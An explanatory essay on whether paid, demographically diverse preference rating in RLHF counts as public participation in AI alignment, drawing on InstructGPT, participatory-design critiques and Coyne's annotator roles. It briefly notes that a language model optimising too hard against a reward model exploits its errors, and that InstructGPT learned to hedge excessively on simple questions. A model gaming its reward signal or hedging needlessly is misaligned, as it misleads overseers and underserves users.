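# Diverse Annotators and Participation in AI Alignment: Does Paid Preference Rating Give People a Say?

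## How paid ratings shape a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow the words it has received. It learns to do this from a very large body of human writing, in a stage called pretraining. After pretraining alone, the model is a poor assistant because it may continue a question instead of answering it, and it reproduces false or abusive patterns from the text it learned from. Developers therefore train it further, and one of their main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually pay people, called annotators or raters, to score or compare the model's outputs. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and adjust the language model to favor outputs that the reward model scores highly.

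Some researchers now recruit raters from different countries, age groups, genders and ethnic groups, and record who gave which rating. They often describe this work as participatory, meaning that it gives people a say in how AI systems behave. Whether it does depends on what happens to the ratings after raters submit them, and on who decides this.

### From the rater's screen to the dataset

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is one of the oldest and fullest public accounts of the process. It describes how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows written requests.

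OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test. The researchers compared each candidate's flags on sensitive text and rankings of model outputs with their own, and applied a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. They also asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. They used this question instead of choosing a varied team directly because, for legal reasons, the company could not hire by demographic criteria. The people who passed were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia.

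The researchers wrote the raters' instructions, amended them during the project and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. They told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to reverse that priority in the final evaluation. A rater who followed the instructions could therefore have given opposite verdicts on the same two answers in the two phases.

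Customers had typed about 26,600 of the prompts in the reward model's training set into OpenAI's test interface, and raters had written about 6,600 more. More than 96% of the data was in English. OpenAI's own models generated the answers, and for each prompt a rater ranked four to nine of them from best to worst, so a single ranking could yield up to 36 pairwise comparisons. Ranking did not let a rater rewrite an answer or explain what all of them had missed. Ouyang and colleagues mention edits and written critiques only as ideas for later work.

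Raters can also score each output, say from 1 to 5, but developers mostly train on comparisons, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Some interfaces also let raters say how much better one answer is. The AI company Anthropic, for example, used an eight-point scale in its early work but then reduced each rating to a binary signal, with one answer chosen and the other rejected, so weak and strong preferences counted the same.

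The developer then checks quality by comparing raters with one another or with "gold" answers that the designers have supplied. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Practice differs between companies. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that Anthropic's researchers did not filter raters by agreement in 2022 and banned only a small number whose work was very poor. Developers can also discard whole batches. In Lambert's example of a typical contract, a vendor delivers ratings over six weeks and the buyer throws out a larger share of the early ones. He thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of such data never reaches a final model, so even a careful rating that the developer has paid for may have no effect.

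When several people judge the same item, someone has to choose an aggregation rule, such as the familiar majority vote, to turn their judgments into one training signal. For most of InstructGPT's comparisons, OpenAI saved money by having only one contractor label each, so it combined the contractors' judgments by training the reward model on them.

### The Bradley-Terry formula and what follows from it

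A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To learn which numbers to return, it needs a rule that connects them to the raters' choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose, and $y_r$ is the one the rater rejected. The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred by the rater to", and $P$ is the probability of that preference. The reward $r_\theta(x, y)$ is the number the model assigns to answer $y$, and $\theta$ represents the model's adjustable parameters. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in rewards $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 0.5 probability of being chosen. An answer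 whose reward is one point higher has a probability of 0.73, and one whose reward is two points higher has a probability of 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to every reward would not change it.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states the assumption behind the formula in its account of the standard method: each answer has a hidden reward, and people's choices reflect it with some random noise. Training searches for the $\theta$ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r))$, averaged over all comparisons. This term is large for any comparison where the model scores the rejected answer higher, and training then raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

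The formula has no symbol for the rater. If 70 out of 100 people prefer the first of two answers, the best-fitting difference in reward is $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85, whether the other 30 clicked carelessly or all belong to one community with a settled objection to that answer.

Once the reward model is ready, the raters' part in training is over for that round. The language model answers a fresh prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimization) shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves older skills, the quantity to maximise is

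$$r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the same model gave it before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away. The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people, and a language model that chases its scores too hard will exploit its errors. When Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into groups, reward models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72% of the time and those of an unfamiliar group 70% of the time. OpenAI ran this last stage on some 31,000 customer prompts without any human labels.

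The ratings still had a large effect. Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The finished model also hedged too much on simple questions. The researchers suspect that this happened because they told raters to reward epistemic humility, and the language model learned to hedge from a reward model trained on those ratings. Nobody ran an experiment to confirm this, but if they are right, the hedging reflected the researchers' preference, which the raters had applied. After training, the developer decides whether to release the model.

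### Doing without the reward model, or without the rater

Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the Bradley-Terry curve but drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It replaces $r_\theta(x, y)$ with $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, so training directly raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The rater's task is unchanged, with the same screen, question and two answers.

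AI-generated feedback goes much further, since a language model makes the comparison. Anthropic introduced the approach in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, and a model picks whichever of two answers fits a given principle better. Anthropic still used human raters at that point. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the reward model was trained on machine labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. The survey cites two reasons to switch to machine labels, the high cost of human labels and the difficulty people have judging systems that outperform them.

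Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of an AI-generated one at less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open models of seven to eight billion parameters on human or synthetic comparisons at matched budgets. They priced a human comparison at $1.30 and a synthetic one at one to two cents, so $1,000 bought 769 human judgments on helpfulness or nearly 100,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic data did at least as well at every budget where they tried both. Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, and it never caught up on summarization.

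The models were small, and another language model judged their answers, although it agreed with two human checkers about as often as the two checkers agreed with each other. The test also measured how often one judge liked the answers. This helps assess whether raters are worth paying from a developer's point of view, which is a separate question from whether anyone ought to ask them.

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. By his account, synthetic text has largely replaced human writing in the earlier stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, but leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Much of the remaining human effort goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. He knows of no open model released with its full human preference data and the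 method of collecting it. This is one author's reading of a secretive industry, but it suggests that human rating persists in 2026 because developers find it useful, and they could reduce it at any time without asking the raters.

### Seven decisions

Coyne sorts the designers' choices into selecting annotators, instructing them, validating their work and aggregating their answers. Whether raters share in decisions also depends on who chooses the outputs they rate, who decides how the result is used and who can reopen the matter later.

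| Decision | Who normally makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask | The developer sets the criteria; a vendor often recruits | OpenAI screened contractors from Upwork and Scale AI |
| What to ask | The developer, in instructions agreed with any vendor | Researchers ranked helpfulness above truthfulness during training |
| Which outputs to show | The developer, whose models write them; customers may supply prompts | InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers from OpenAI's models |
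| Which raters or ratings to drop | The developer and the vendor | OpenAI's soft cut-off at 75% agreement with its researchers |
| How to combine the ratings | The developer's researchers | A single reward model for all of InstructGPT's raters |
| Whether to use the result | The developer | Buyers leave some purchased batches out of the final model |
| Who may reopen the matter | The developer, through new instructions or a new round of training | Raters could ask questions in a chat room; researchers answered them |

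Raters usually make none of the seven decisions. They do have discretion within the task, and it can be considerable when instructions are loose. Coyne quotes Anthropic's researchers as having let their workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the preferences in InstructGPT came from their raters, from themselves as writers of the instructions, and from the customers who wrote the prompts. They did not claim that any of these was the right source. The mathematics does not require this division of labour, so a developer could hand over any of the seven decisions.

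### Why researchers began to record who the raters are

For a long time, people who built labelled datasets treated disagreement as error. They collected several judgments on each item and released the majority judgment as the "ground truth". *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes this practice as common and criticises it because it can exclude the perspectives of minority annotators. If seven raters from one group find a comment harmless and three from another find it insulting, the published label is "harmless". Later users of the dataset cannot tell this case from one in which the three dissenting raters were not paying attention.

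*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) measured how closely individual annotators agreed with the majority label on eight labelling tasks in three datasets. On many of the tasks, a significant proportion of annotators had very low agreement, with scores of 0.4 or below. Some of this disagreement was surely noise, but agreement could also vary significantly between socio-demographic groups, which noise alone would not readily explain. Most published datasets left out the information needed to detect such differences. The paper recommended releasing each annotator's labels, along with social and demographic details where developers could share them responsibly.

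*Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), which examined two datasets for detecting sexism, found that combining annotators' labels into a single label was still the main approach. It also found that the majority label captures opinion well when the sexism is clear and annotators mostly agree. Aggregation loses information about opinion in contested cases, where a developer would most want to know who objected.

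Demographic preference datasets, which link each rating to facts about the rater, grew out of this concern. DICES covers judgments of whether a chatbot's replies are safe. PRISM covers conversations with language models, and its subtitle calls the feedback "participatory". Researchers can use these records to see whose judgments went into a model and whose lost out, but the records don't determine who makes the seven decisions.

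On one view, people who rate a model's outputs play a small but real part in shaping it, and recruiting more diverse raters includes people whom developers had left out. On the opposing view, raters only supply data for decisions that the developer makes. However diverse they are, they have no share in those decisions until they can influence which questions are asked or how their answers are used, or have the right to contest the result.

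## The view that participation requires a share in decisions

The case against counting paid rating as participation goes back to a dispute over American cities in the 1960s. Federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods had adopted slogans such as "maximum feasible participation", and officials and residents disagreed about what the slogans promised. Sherry Arnstein, who had been chief adviser on citizen participation to one of these programmes, Model Cities, defined citizen participation as citizen power in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). In her view, people participate when they join in setting goals, allocating tax money, running programmes and handing out benefits such as contracts. She sorted what officials called participation into eight rungs, according to how much power residents had over the result.

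| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Residents have full managerial power |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents hold most of the decision-making seats |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Residents negotiate and make trade-offs with officials |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Residents advise, and officials keep the right to decide |
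| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials ask for opinions in surveys, meetings and hearings |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Officials tell residents about their rights and options, often with no channel for a reply |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Officials set out to correct residents' attitudes |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Officials put residents on powerless committees to win their support |

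Arnstein placed consultation among the token forms of participation because officials who ask for opinions give no assurance that they will take them into account. She accepted that asking could be a legitimate step towards fuller participation, but considered it a sham when officials stopped there, since they could then show that they had involved people without changing anything.

She also distrusted people's survey answers. Many surveys found that poor mothers wanted small playgrounds near their homes, but most had answered without knowing their other options. She thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that a free health insurance plan was possible. InstructGPT's raters were in a similar position because they could only rank the answers they were shown.

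One of her cases, however, shows that consultation can change a plan. Local shopkeepers in Denver were overcharging residents, and planners assumed that the residents needed consumer education. Residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and advice and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions in the neighbourhood instead. The residents changed the plan by rejecting the planners' diagnosis and explaining why, which a rater choosing between two answers cannot do.

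Paid rating reaches the fourth rung of this ladder at best. When researchers ask raters for their own opinions, as they do for demographic preference datasets, rating is most similar to an attitude survey. InstructGPT's contractors were arguably lower on the ladder, since OpenAI mostly asked them to apply its own standard.

Payment does not determine whether people have a share in decisions. Arnstein wrote that officials could hire poor residents at any of the eight rungs of her ladder, either to co-opt them or to use their skills. Some residents were so tired of surveys that they demanded a fee for each interview. A fee would have made the surveys fairer, but it would not have given residents more power over decisions.

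Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and said that real programmes might need 150 rungs. It also treats the powerless and the powerful as two uniform groups, though she knew that neither is. The ladder fits even less well for a pool of raters from dozens of countries, who have no common neighbourhood and may want opposite things from a model.

### Workers and the tools they would use

Participatory design, the practice of designing a technology together with the people it will affect, has a similar political origin. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace it to Scandinavian researchers of the 1970s and 1980s who wanted "workplace democracy", a system of structured consultation and dialogue that would give workers more control over wages and the allocation of tasks. One strand, the Collective Resource Approach, spread knowledge about new technologies among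 workers and helped unions to negotiate with employers over their adoption. Workers also helped to design the systems they would use. The programme thus included consultation, but the workers consulted also had a union that could bargain afterwards.

Large American companies took up participatory design for office technology in the same decades, but their aim was to make better products at lower cost. Involving end users helped close the gap between designers and the daily work. Customers sometimes got a better product, but Birhane and colleagues add that this version did not need to benefit the people who took part in the design and was very unlikely to empower them.

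Preference rating looks much more like the American version. Banerjee and colleagues compare human and synthetic ratings by price and results, which is a sensible test if the aim is a better product. The test would make no sense under the Scandinavian aim, because even a cheap and accurate simulation of the union's negotiators could not replace them.

### Work, consultation and justice

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) deliberately use "participation" broadly and divide it into three forms.

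Participation as work covers everyone whose labour goes into a machine-learning system. ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs, laid the foundations for modern image recognition. Hundreds of thousands of photographers took the pictures, and workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks labelled them. People who solve picture puzzles to prove they are human also participate in this sense. Much of this work happens without consent, acknowledgement or pay.

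Participation as consultation means short projects in which designers ask various groups for their views at some stage. City planners often do this. When a city requires a workshop before it grants a permit, the workshop can become a performance whose results the experts ignore. Participation as justice means a long partnership, built on trust and mutual benefit, in which designers work with people instead of for them.

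Under this scheme, paid rating is work, and it is also consultation when raters give their own opinions. The charge of participation-washing is that someone has described work or consultation as partnership. Sloane and colleagues make different demands for each kind of participation. People who do the work should be able to consent, opt out and be compensated. Organizations that consult people should design the process for its particular context, and those that claim participation serves justice should make a long-term commitment and share what they know. A developer can meet all the demands about work without giving raters any more influence over the model.

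They also doubt that a company could ever meet the standard of justice, and call "design justice" in a corporate setting almost an oxymoron. This weakens the charge somewhat, because a standard that no company can meet gives a developer little guidance on what to change.

The cases Birhane and colleagues describe are more useful here because some involve annotation. In 2018 the Māori community in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in its language, Te Reo Māori, within ten days. That was enough to build speech recognition and spell-checkers. The community then kept the recordings from companies and set up its own protocols for their use. It insisted that Māori people build any technology based on the recordings and benefit directly from it. The annotators did much the same task as annotators elsewhere, but their community decided what would happen to the labels.

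Masakhane, a network working on machine translation for African languages, gave participants more say within the project. More than 400 people from over 20 countries took part, without fixed roles. They voted on meeting agendas and had forums where they could object or veto. But companies with more data and computing power could use what the network published to improve their own products, with little benefit to the people who speak those languages.

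Birhane and colleagues use the term co-optation for a powerful body taking over other people's participation for its own ends. Their oldest example is British colonial rule in the 1920s, which worked through local chiefs to appear participatory and so claim legitimacy. They conclude that people should not confuse participation with consultation, inclusion or labour. A person can belong to a group without ever voting, writing or acting in it. Exercises run by private companies also cannot replace democratic politics, where citizens hold rights and decision-makers answer to them. Several of these researchers worked at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, so some of the criticism came from inside the industry.

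### What participatory AI projects let people decide

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) classify participation in more detail than the ladder does. They ask four questions about any project: why it needs participation, what is open to discussion, who takes part, and in what form. For each question they distinguish four modes. Designers may consult people, for instance by having them rank policies. They may include people in deliberation over options the designers have already defined, or collaborate with them in drafting the options. In the fourth mode, people own the process, which means they shape the procedure as well as decide the outcome.

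The researchers then coded 80 papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI systems. All 80 projects let people shape the user interface. Eight let them influence the model itself, for example the features it used or the objective it pursued, and eight, not necessarily the same ones, involved people in shaping the system's scope and purpose. In 74, the project leaders chose who took part. Sixty-eight gathered preferences or values through methods such as surveys and interviews, and 57 of those did so only once. No project let people rule out AI as a solution, though this is partly because the researchers had searched for AI projects. The papers covered everything from robots to welfare services, so the figures show how the field tends to work but are weak evidence about preference datasets in particular.

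Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, applied the same four questions to RLHF. Its purpose is to improve the model by standards the developer has set. Anyone who can supply the required amount of feedback can take part, usually by ranking pairs of outputs, and their feedback can only adjust a model that already exists. They placed RLHF, as developers usually practise it, in the consulting mode on all four questions.

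To find out why consultation is so common, Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had written papers in their sample. Many had wanted to give participants more say, but managers' targets, funding, short academic terms and the pressure to publish had limited their plans. Often they could discuss with participants how to deploy a system but not whether to. One said that by "participatory" they meant two hours, and argued that this was better than nothing. Another was "a little jaded" about companies' willingness to change course because of what participants wanted. A third admitted that the team had started with the people it could easily reach and had left out those it most wanted to benefit. The researchers had approached 23 people, and the 12 who agreed to talk may have been unusually reflective. Still, they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortcomings of their own published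 work.

Some projects later replaced people with proxies. Employees stood in for users who shared their background, and teachers for children. Other teams trained a model on participants' choices and let it vote for them, assuming that a model that predicts people's preferences is equivalent to those preferences. Using a reward model relies on much the same assumption. One interviewee saw it fail during the exercise itself. Many participants began by favouring their own access to a resource, but after a series of comparisons they started to weigh poverty and other people's needs, so a model fitted to their early answers would have voted according to views they no longer held.

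### Five alignment projects on one rung

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, apply this criticism to language model datasets. They review five projects that tried to widen the range of people whose values shape a model. PRISM gathered preferences from 1,500 English speakers, and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI took suggestions for a list of principles from about 1,000 Americans. Another project paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts, so that developers could train models to handle them. A fourth is collecting views on ten specific uses from around 15,000 people in five countries. STELA, the smallest, held focus groups with 44 participants, who could debate and were apparently well paid.

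Peter and Devlin place all five at the consultative end of the scale, because participants supplied input but had no power over a model's final configuration. Neither the 15,000 respondents nor STELA's unhurried discussions changed that. Suresh and colleagues rate Collective Constitutional AI slightly higher. They place its aims and choice of participants in the including mode, but agree that what was at stake and the form of the exercise were consultative.

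The verdict is too strong if it means that participants had no influence. Ratings can change a model a great deal, as InstructGPT's did, but raters do not control whether or how their ratings change it.

Peter and Devlin also give a theoretical reason to expect little from wider recruitment. Companies that own the models decide what counts as harmful or helpful, and their products spread that judgment to a very large public, which makes it look normal and strengthens the companies' position. Peter and Devlin write that inclusion through those who hold power "does not – and cannot – dislodge this power". Their five example projects support "does not" but are not enough to establish "cannot", which rests on the theory they take from the philosopher Michel Foucault. They also value PRISM as a source of evidence about where people's preferences conflict.

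### The argument in steps

These critics come from different fields and do not all put the matter in the same way, but their shared case comes to this:

1. People participate in a decision only if they hold some share of the power to settle it. The share may lie in choosing the question, the options or the outcome.
2. In paid preference rating as developers usually run it, the developer chooses the question and the options, combines the answers and may set them aside.
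3. Recruiting a more diverse pool changes what the developer learns, and leaves those powers with the developer.
4. Therefore, paid rating by a diverse pool is not participation in deciding how a model behaves.

The argument depends mainly on the definition of participation in its first line. Who makes the decisions is documented, and it is hard to see how recruiting different annotators could by itself change that. But someone who thinks being heard is already a modest form of participation can accept both points and still reject the conclusion.

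Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that voters do not usually decide how and when a vote takes place, and have no guarantee of winning. Voting still meets the definition of participation if the definition requires a share in the decision rather than a guarantee of the outcome. A single vote may count for as little as a single rating, but a losing candidate cannot choose to ignore the count, whereas a developer can choose not to use a batch of ratings. Raters would not need to run the company to meet the requirement, because binding input on a few questions would be enough.

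Arnstein gave a practical reason for the definition, which is that without some transfer of power, those in charge can claim to have considered every side while only some sides benefit. The Māori case provides another reason. People there did ordinary annotation, but they also plainly had a say because they controlled how the data was used. If supplying data were enough to count as participation, ImageNet's photographers would have participated in designing image recognition, most of them without knowing it. Few people would understand a "participatory" AI system to mean that.

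### Whether consultation is enough for some purposes

Delgado and colleagues, whose framework the critics use, decline to rank its modes of participation. They say the framework describes projects, and that giving participants ownership need not be the right goal for every project. Peter and Devlin agree that no form of participation is intrinsically better, and work through two imagined cases. In the first, communities could train a language model to speak for video-game characters that represent them, license it to studios, and withdraw it if they disliked a storyline. No community would need another's consent. In the second, a chatbot advises voters. If each party ran its own chatbot, citizens might end up in separate echo chambers, so Peter and Devlin would leave some authority with a central public body.

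If the amount of power participants should have depends on the purpose, consultation may be enough for some purposes. A developer who wants to know which replies people in different countries find insulting has good reason to ask them, but no obvious duty to let them run the project.

The critics can grant this and keep their conclusion, because consultation that serves its purpose well is still consultation. Birhane and colleagues ask only that people stop calling it something else. Peter and Devlin's voter-advice case also gives less support than it first seems to for the present practice, in which a company buys ratings. The central authority they have in mind is a democratic or independent institution, and they want parties, citizens and monitoring committees to have real agency in the design.

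Delgado and colleagues disagree with the interviewees who said that any participation is better than none. Drawing on earlier critiques rather than their own interviews, they argue that participation may be worse than none when it exploits the people involved, strengthens those who already dominate a community, or replaces a more meaningful process. It is unclear whether diverse rating has replaced anything better, since a developer that stopped paying raters might use synthetic judgments and consult nobody.

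The reply therefore justifies rating but not calling it participation. If the purpose is to measure opinion, raters lose nothing by having no power over decisions, as long as nobody misleads them about this. But a developer that wants to claim the public helped decide how its model behaves needs raters to have that power.

### Whether anyone could offer more

Suresh and colleagues describe a "participatory ceiling", or limit on participation, for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other developers adapt to particular uses. They attribute this ceiling to companies controlling most of these models and having little reason to share that control. The companies answer to shareholders, guard their intellectual property, and expose themselves to public criticism when they partner with advocacy groups.

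The other cause would remain even if a university, a government or an open-source community were in charge. People contribute best on matters they know at first hand, and a foundation model is supposed to work everywhere. A teacher can say a good deal about the risks of a tutoring program in her own classroom, but she has much less experience to draw on when asked whether being respectful or conveying clear intentions matters more in a general-purpose model. Each community also competes with a vast number of others for a single developer's attention.

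This looks like a defence of developers, since it seems unfair to blame them for withholding what nobody could give. An interviewee in Delgado and colleagues' study made a cruder version of the argument, saying that full participation would mean people coming to the office and making every decision, with no time left for their own lives. Delgado and colleagues rightly call this a straw man, because people can have a share in decisions without taking part in all of them.

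Suresh and colleagues instead conclude from the ceiling that participation should move to where people can use it. They propose two layers on top of the foundation model. In the first, organisations from one field, such as health care, would build shared data, audits and rules. In the second, the people affected by a particular use would shape it or reject it. They imagine a tool that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. Patient groups would pool recordings of different dialects and accents, use them to adapt a common speech model, and name the harms that auditors should look for. Patients and staff at each clinic would then decide whether they wanted the tool.

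The example is hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues discussed it with a specialist in the field. They acknowledge several difficulties. It could become unclear which layer is responsible for harm. A body that spoke for a very large field could become as remote as the companies, and powerful interests could capture it. The work would also fall on people who already have little time or money. Suresh and colleagues identify where a share in decisions might be feasible, but nobody has yet shown that their proposal works.

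The ceiling does not make consultation count as participation either. A developer that cannot offer a share in decisions can say so and call its ratings a survey. One cause of the ceiling is fixed, since no developer can make a general-purpose model local, but the other, a company's reluctance to share control, is a choice that its managers or the law could change. A developer could let raters propose questions, publish its reasons for setting their answers aside, or give them a way to appeal, all without making its model less general.

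## The view that a rater's standing depends on how the process is designed

The critics' argument covers paid rating only as developers usually run it. Coyne has examined in detail what would follow if a developer ran it differently. He thinks researchers use the word "annotator" for three different jobs and seldom say which they mean. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at, supply evidence about something the designers want to know, or have some authority over how the system behaves because they represent the wider public. Only the last job gives raters a share in decisions. On this view, whether paid rating is participation depends on how the developer chose the raters, what it asked them and how it treated their answers.

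### One question in three roles

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a line from a popular song, and the chatbot quotes the line, including a slur. A rater reads the exchange and has to answer "Is this output offensive?"

If a rater's job is to extend the designers' judgment, she should answer as she thinks they would. When they believe her answer is wrong, they have no reason to let it stand, because she was trying to match their view.

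If a rater is supplying evidence, the designers have a reason to take her answer seriously even when they disagree with it. Coyne distinguishes two kinds of evidence she could give. The first concerns facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a quoted slur will distress the people it refers to. The second concerns what a community thinks, such as whether most of its members find the slur offensive. She can provide evidence of a community's opinion because she is good at judging what other people think, or because she belongs to a representative pool, in which case her own reaction is the data.

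If a rater has authority, her answer counts because of who she is. Designers who treat an answer as evidence update their beliefs and then decide what to do. A rater with authority gives them a reason to act whether or not their beliefs change, much as a referee's decision does for a player who thinks it is mistaken. Coyne describes such raters as a "mini-legislature". He uses "authority" in a modest sense, to mean the ability to give other people somewhat binding reasons even when they disagree, and he does not think it should be unlimited. The raters could settle hard cases about what is offensive, but they would still have to interpret "offensive" reasonably.

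Applied to the song, Coyne's advice for each role looks like this:

| | Extending the designers' judgment | Evidence about a fact | Evidence about opinion | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | People likely to answer as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge or experience | A representative pool, or good judges of what others think | A random, representative draw from the public |
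| Instructions | Does this break company policy on offensive language? | Given what you know, would this distress the people it refers to? | Would most people find this offensive? | Is this so offensive that the system should not produce it? |
| Validation | Compare raters with the designers' answers, or with one another | Compare raters with one another | Avoid both comparisons | Avoid both comparisons |
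| Aggregation | Usually a single yes or no | Usually a single yes or no | The percentage who say yes | A question of fairness, with majority rule as a starting point |

Agreement between raters indicates good work only when a question has one right answer. If 40% of a country finds a lyric offensive, a representative pool of raters will split 40 to 60, and a low agreement score will make their work look careless. A developer that then removed the dissenters would distort the range of opinion it set out to measure. Labeling by majority vote would also leave out the view of the 40%.

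When raters have authority, choosing a rule for combining their answers is a moral decision. Coyne starts from majority rule because people often accept it even when they lose, particularly if they vote on many questions and can expect to win some. This reason is much weaker for a minority that always loses because its preferences differ so sharply from everyone else's, and he allows that the designers may then need to give its answers more weight.

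On its own, the question "Is this output offensive?" fits every column of the table, so raters may interpret it differently. One may try to guess company policy, another may think about her neighbours, and a third may vote for the chatbot she would like to have. Coyne calls this fragmentation. He hypothesizes that it may partly explain why raters in published studies often agree so little, and he calls for experiments on how instructions change what raters think they are doing.

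### What diversity adds in each role

Many researchers want more diverse or representative raters, but Coyne complains that few explain why. He thinks the demand is misplaced if raters extend the designers' judgment. We would then expect the raters to resemble the designers, since similar people are more likely to reach the same verdicts. He makes an exception for cases where the designers want the system to follow the community's standards. They should then choose raters who can track those standards.

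When the ratings are evidence about opinion, the pool should be representative, which is different from being diverse. Suppose the slur refers to a group that makes up 10% of the population, and that 70% of the group and 20% of everyone else find the lyric offensive. The national figure is then 25%. A pool of 100 people in the right proportions will give a figure close to that, but it will include only about ten members of the group, too few to estimate the group's opinion well. A pool of 50 people from the group and 50 from outside it will give a much better estimate of the group's opinion, but without weighting it will put the national figure at about 45%.

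When the ratings are evidence about a fact, proportions matter less. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the theory that people's social position affects what they can know. On this theory, often only people in the relevant position can foresee how a decision will harm them, so a pool needs a wide range of people to notice a wide range of harms. This fits badly with his own advice to reduce factual ratings to a single yes or no. If only three raters in a hundred know why a word is hurtful, a majority vote will discard what they know. Coyne is aware of this danger. He uses the term "self-defeat" for cases where one part of a rating process undermines another, and one of his examples is recruiting varied raters and then averaging away their differences.

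When raters have authority over a decision, the argument for diversity is about fairness. Nobody elected them, so the pool's only claim to authority is that its members were chosen at random and resemble the public. Leaving a group out of an opinion survey makes the survey less accurate, but leaving it out of a pool with authority denies the group its part in the decision. Random selection can also leave a group out, since a panel of 12 people drawn by lot has a 28% probability of containing nobody from a group that makes up 10% of the population. Coyne mentions the view that small minorities should have some influence even when their numbers would not ordinarily earn them a seat. On that view, a fair panel would sometimes have to be more diverse than the public.

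### Whether a pool of raters could have authority

Coyne finds it implausible that a single annotator has any authority just because a company hired her. He thinks a group of annotators could acquire it, but only if they are a random or representative sample of the general population and the developer consents to their authority. For the first condition, he relies on philosophers who argue that political representatives should be chosen by lot instead of elected.

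A developer could meet the first condition, at some expense. InstructGPT's contractors did not meet it. People who sign up to rating platforms have chosen that kind of work, so even a pool that matches the census on age, gender and ethnicity may differ from the public in other ways. Coyne attributes the shortage of properly representative datasets to the high cost of annotation and the heavy use of crowdworkers. A real lottery would require inviting people from a list that covers nearly everyone, paying them, and persuading enough of those who first said no to take part. The developer would also need to decide which population counts as "general" for a product with users in many countries.

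Coyne's phrase "random or representative" obscures a choice between two ways of selecting people. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of deciding, which is a reason to call the outcome fair even if the panel is slightly unrepresentative. Filling quotas with volunteers produces a group that resembles the public, but people who never heard about the task had no chance to join. The philosophers he cites give more support to the lottery, but quotas would be far easier for developers.

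The second condition is harder to meet because the developer has to give something up. Coyne admits that consent is seldom explicit, but says that where it exists, one can infer it from how the designers construct the role and word the instructions. That seems too lenient, because a developer can ask raters what the system should do and still discard their answers. Clear consent would be a promise, made before the answers arrive, that states which questions the raters will settle and what the developer will do if it dislikes the result.

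Raters who met both conditions would still have limited power. They would rule on particular outputs, and the reward model would extend their rulings to prompts they never saw. Coyne also lets the designers choose which values raters judge and how to combine the judgments, whereas members of a real legislature can usually propose business of their own. These authoritative raters would nevertheless participate by the critics' definition, because they would settle some of the outcomes, while raters in Coyne's other two roles would not. Coyne and the critics therefore disagree less than one might expect.

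One objection is that raters answer to the people who set up the process, and so cannot have independent authority over them. Coyne replies that an organization can create a body and give it some of the organization's authority, or even authority over the organization. Governments do this when they set up independent agencies to make decisions or to supervise the government. Likewise, designers could fix the values and the aggregation rule and then not interfere.

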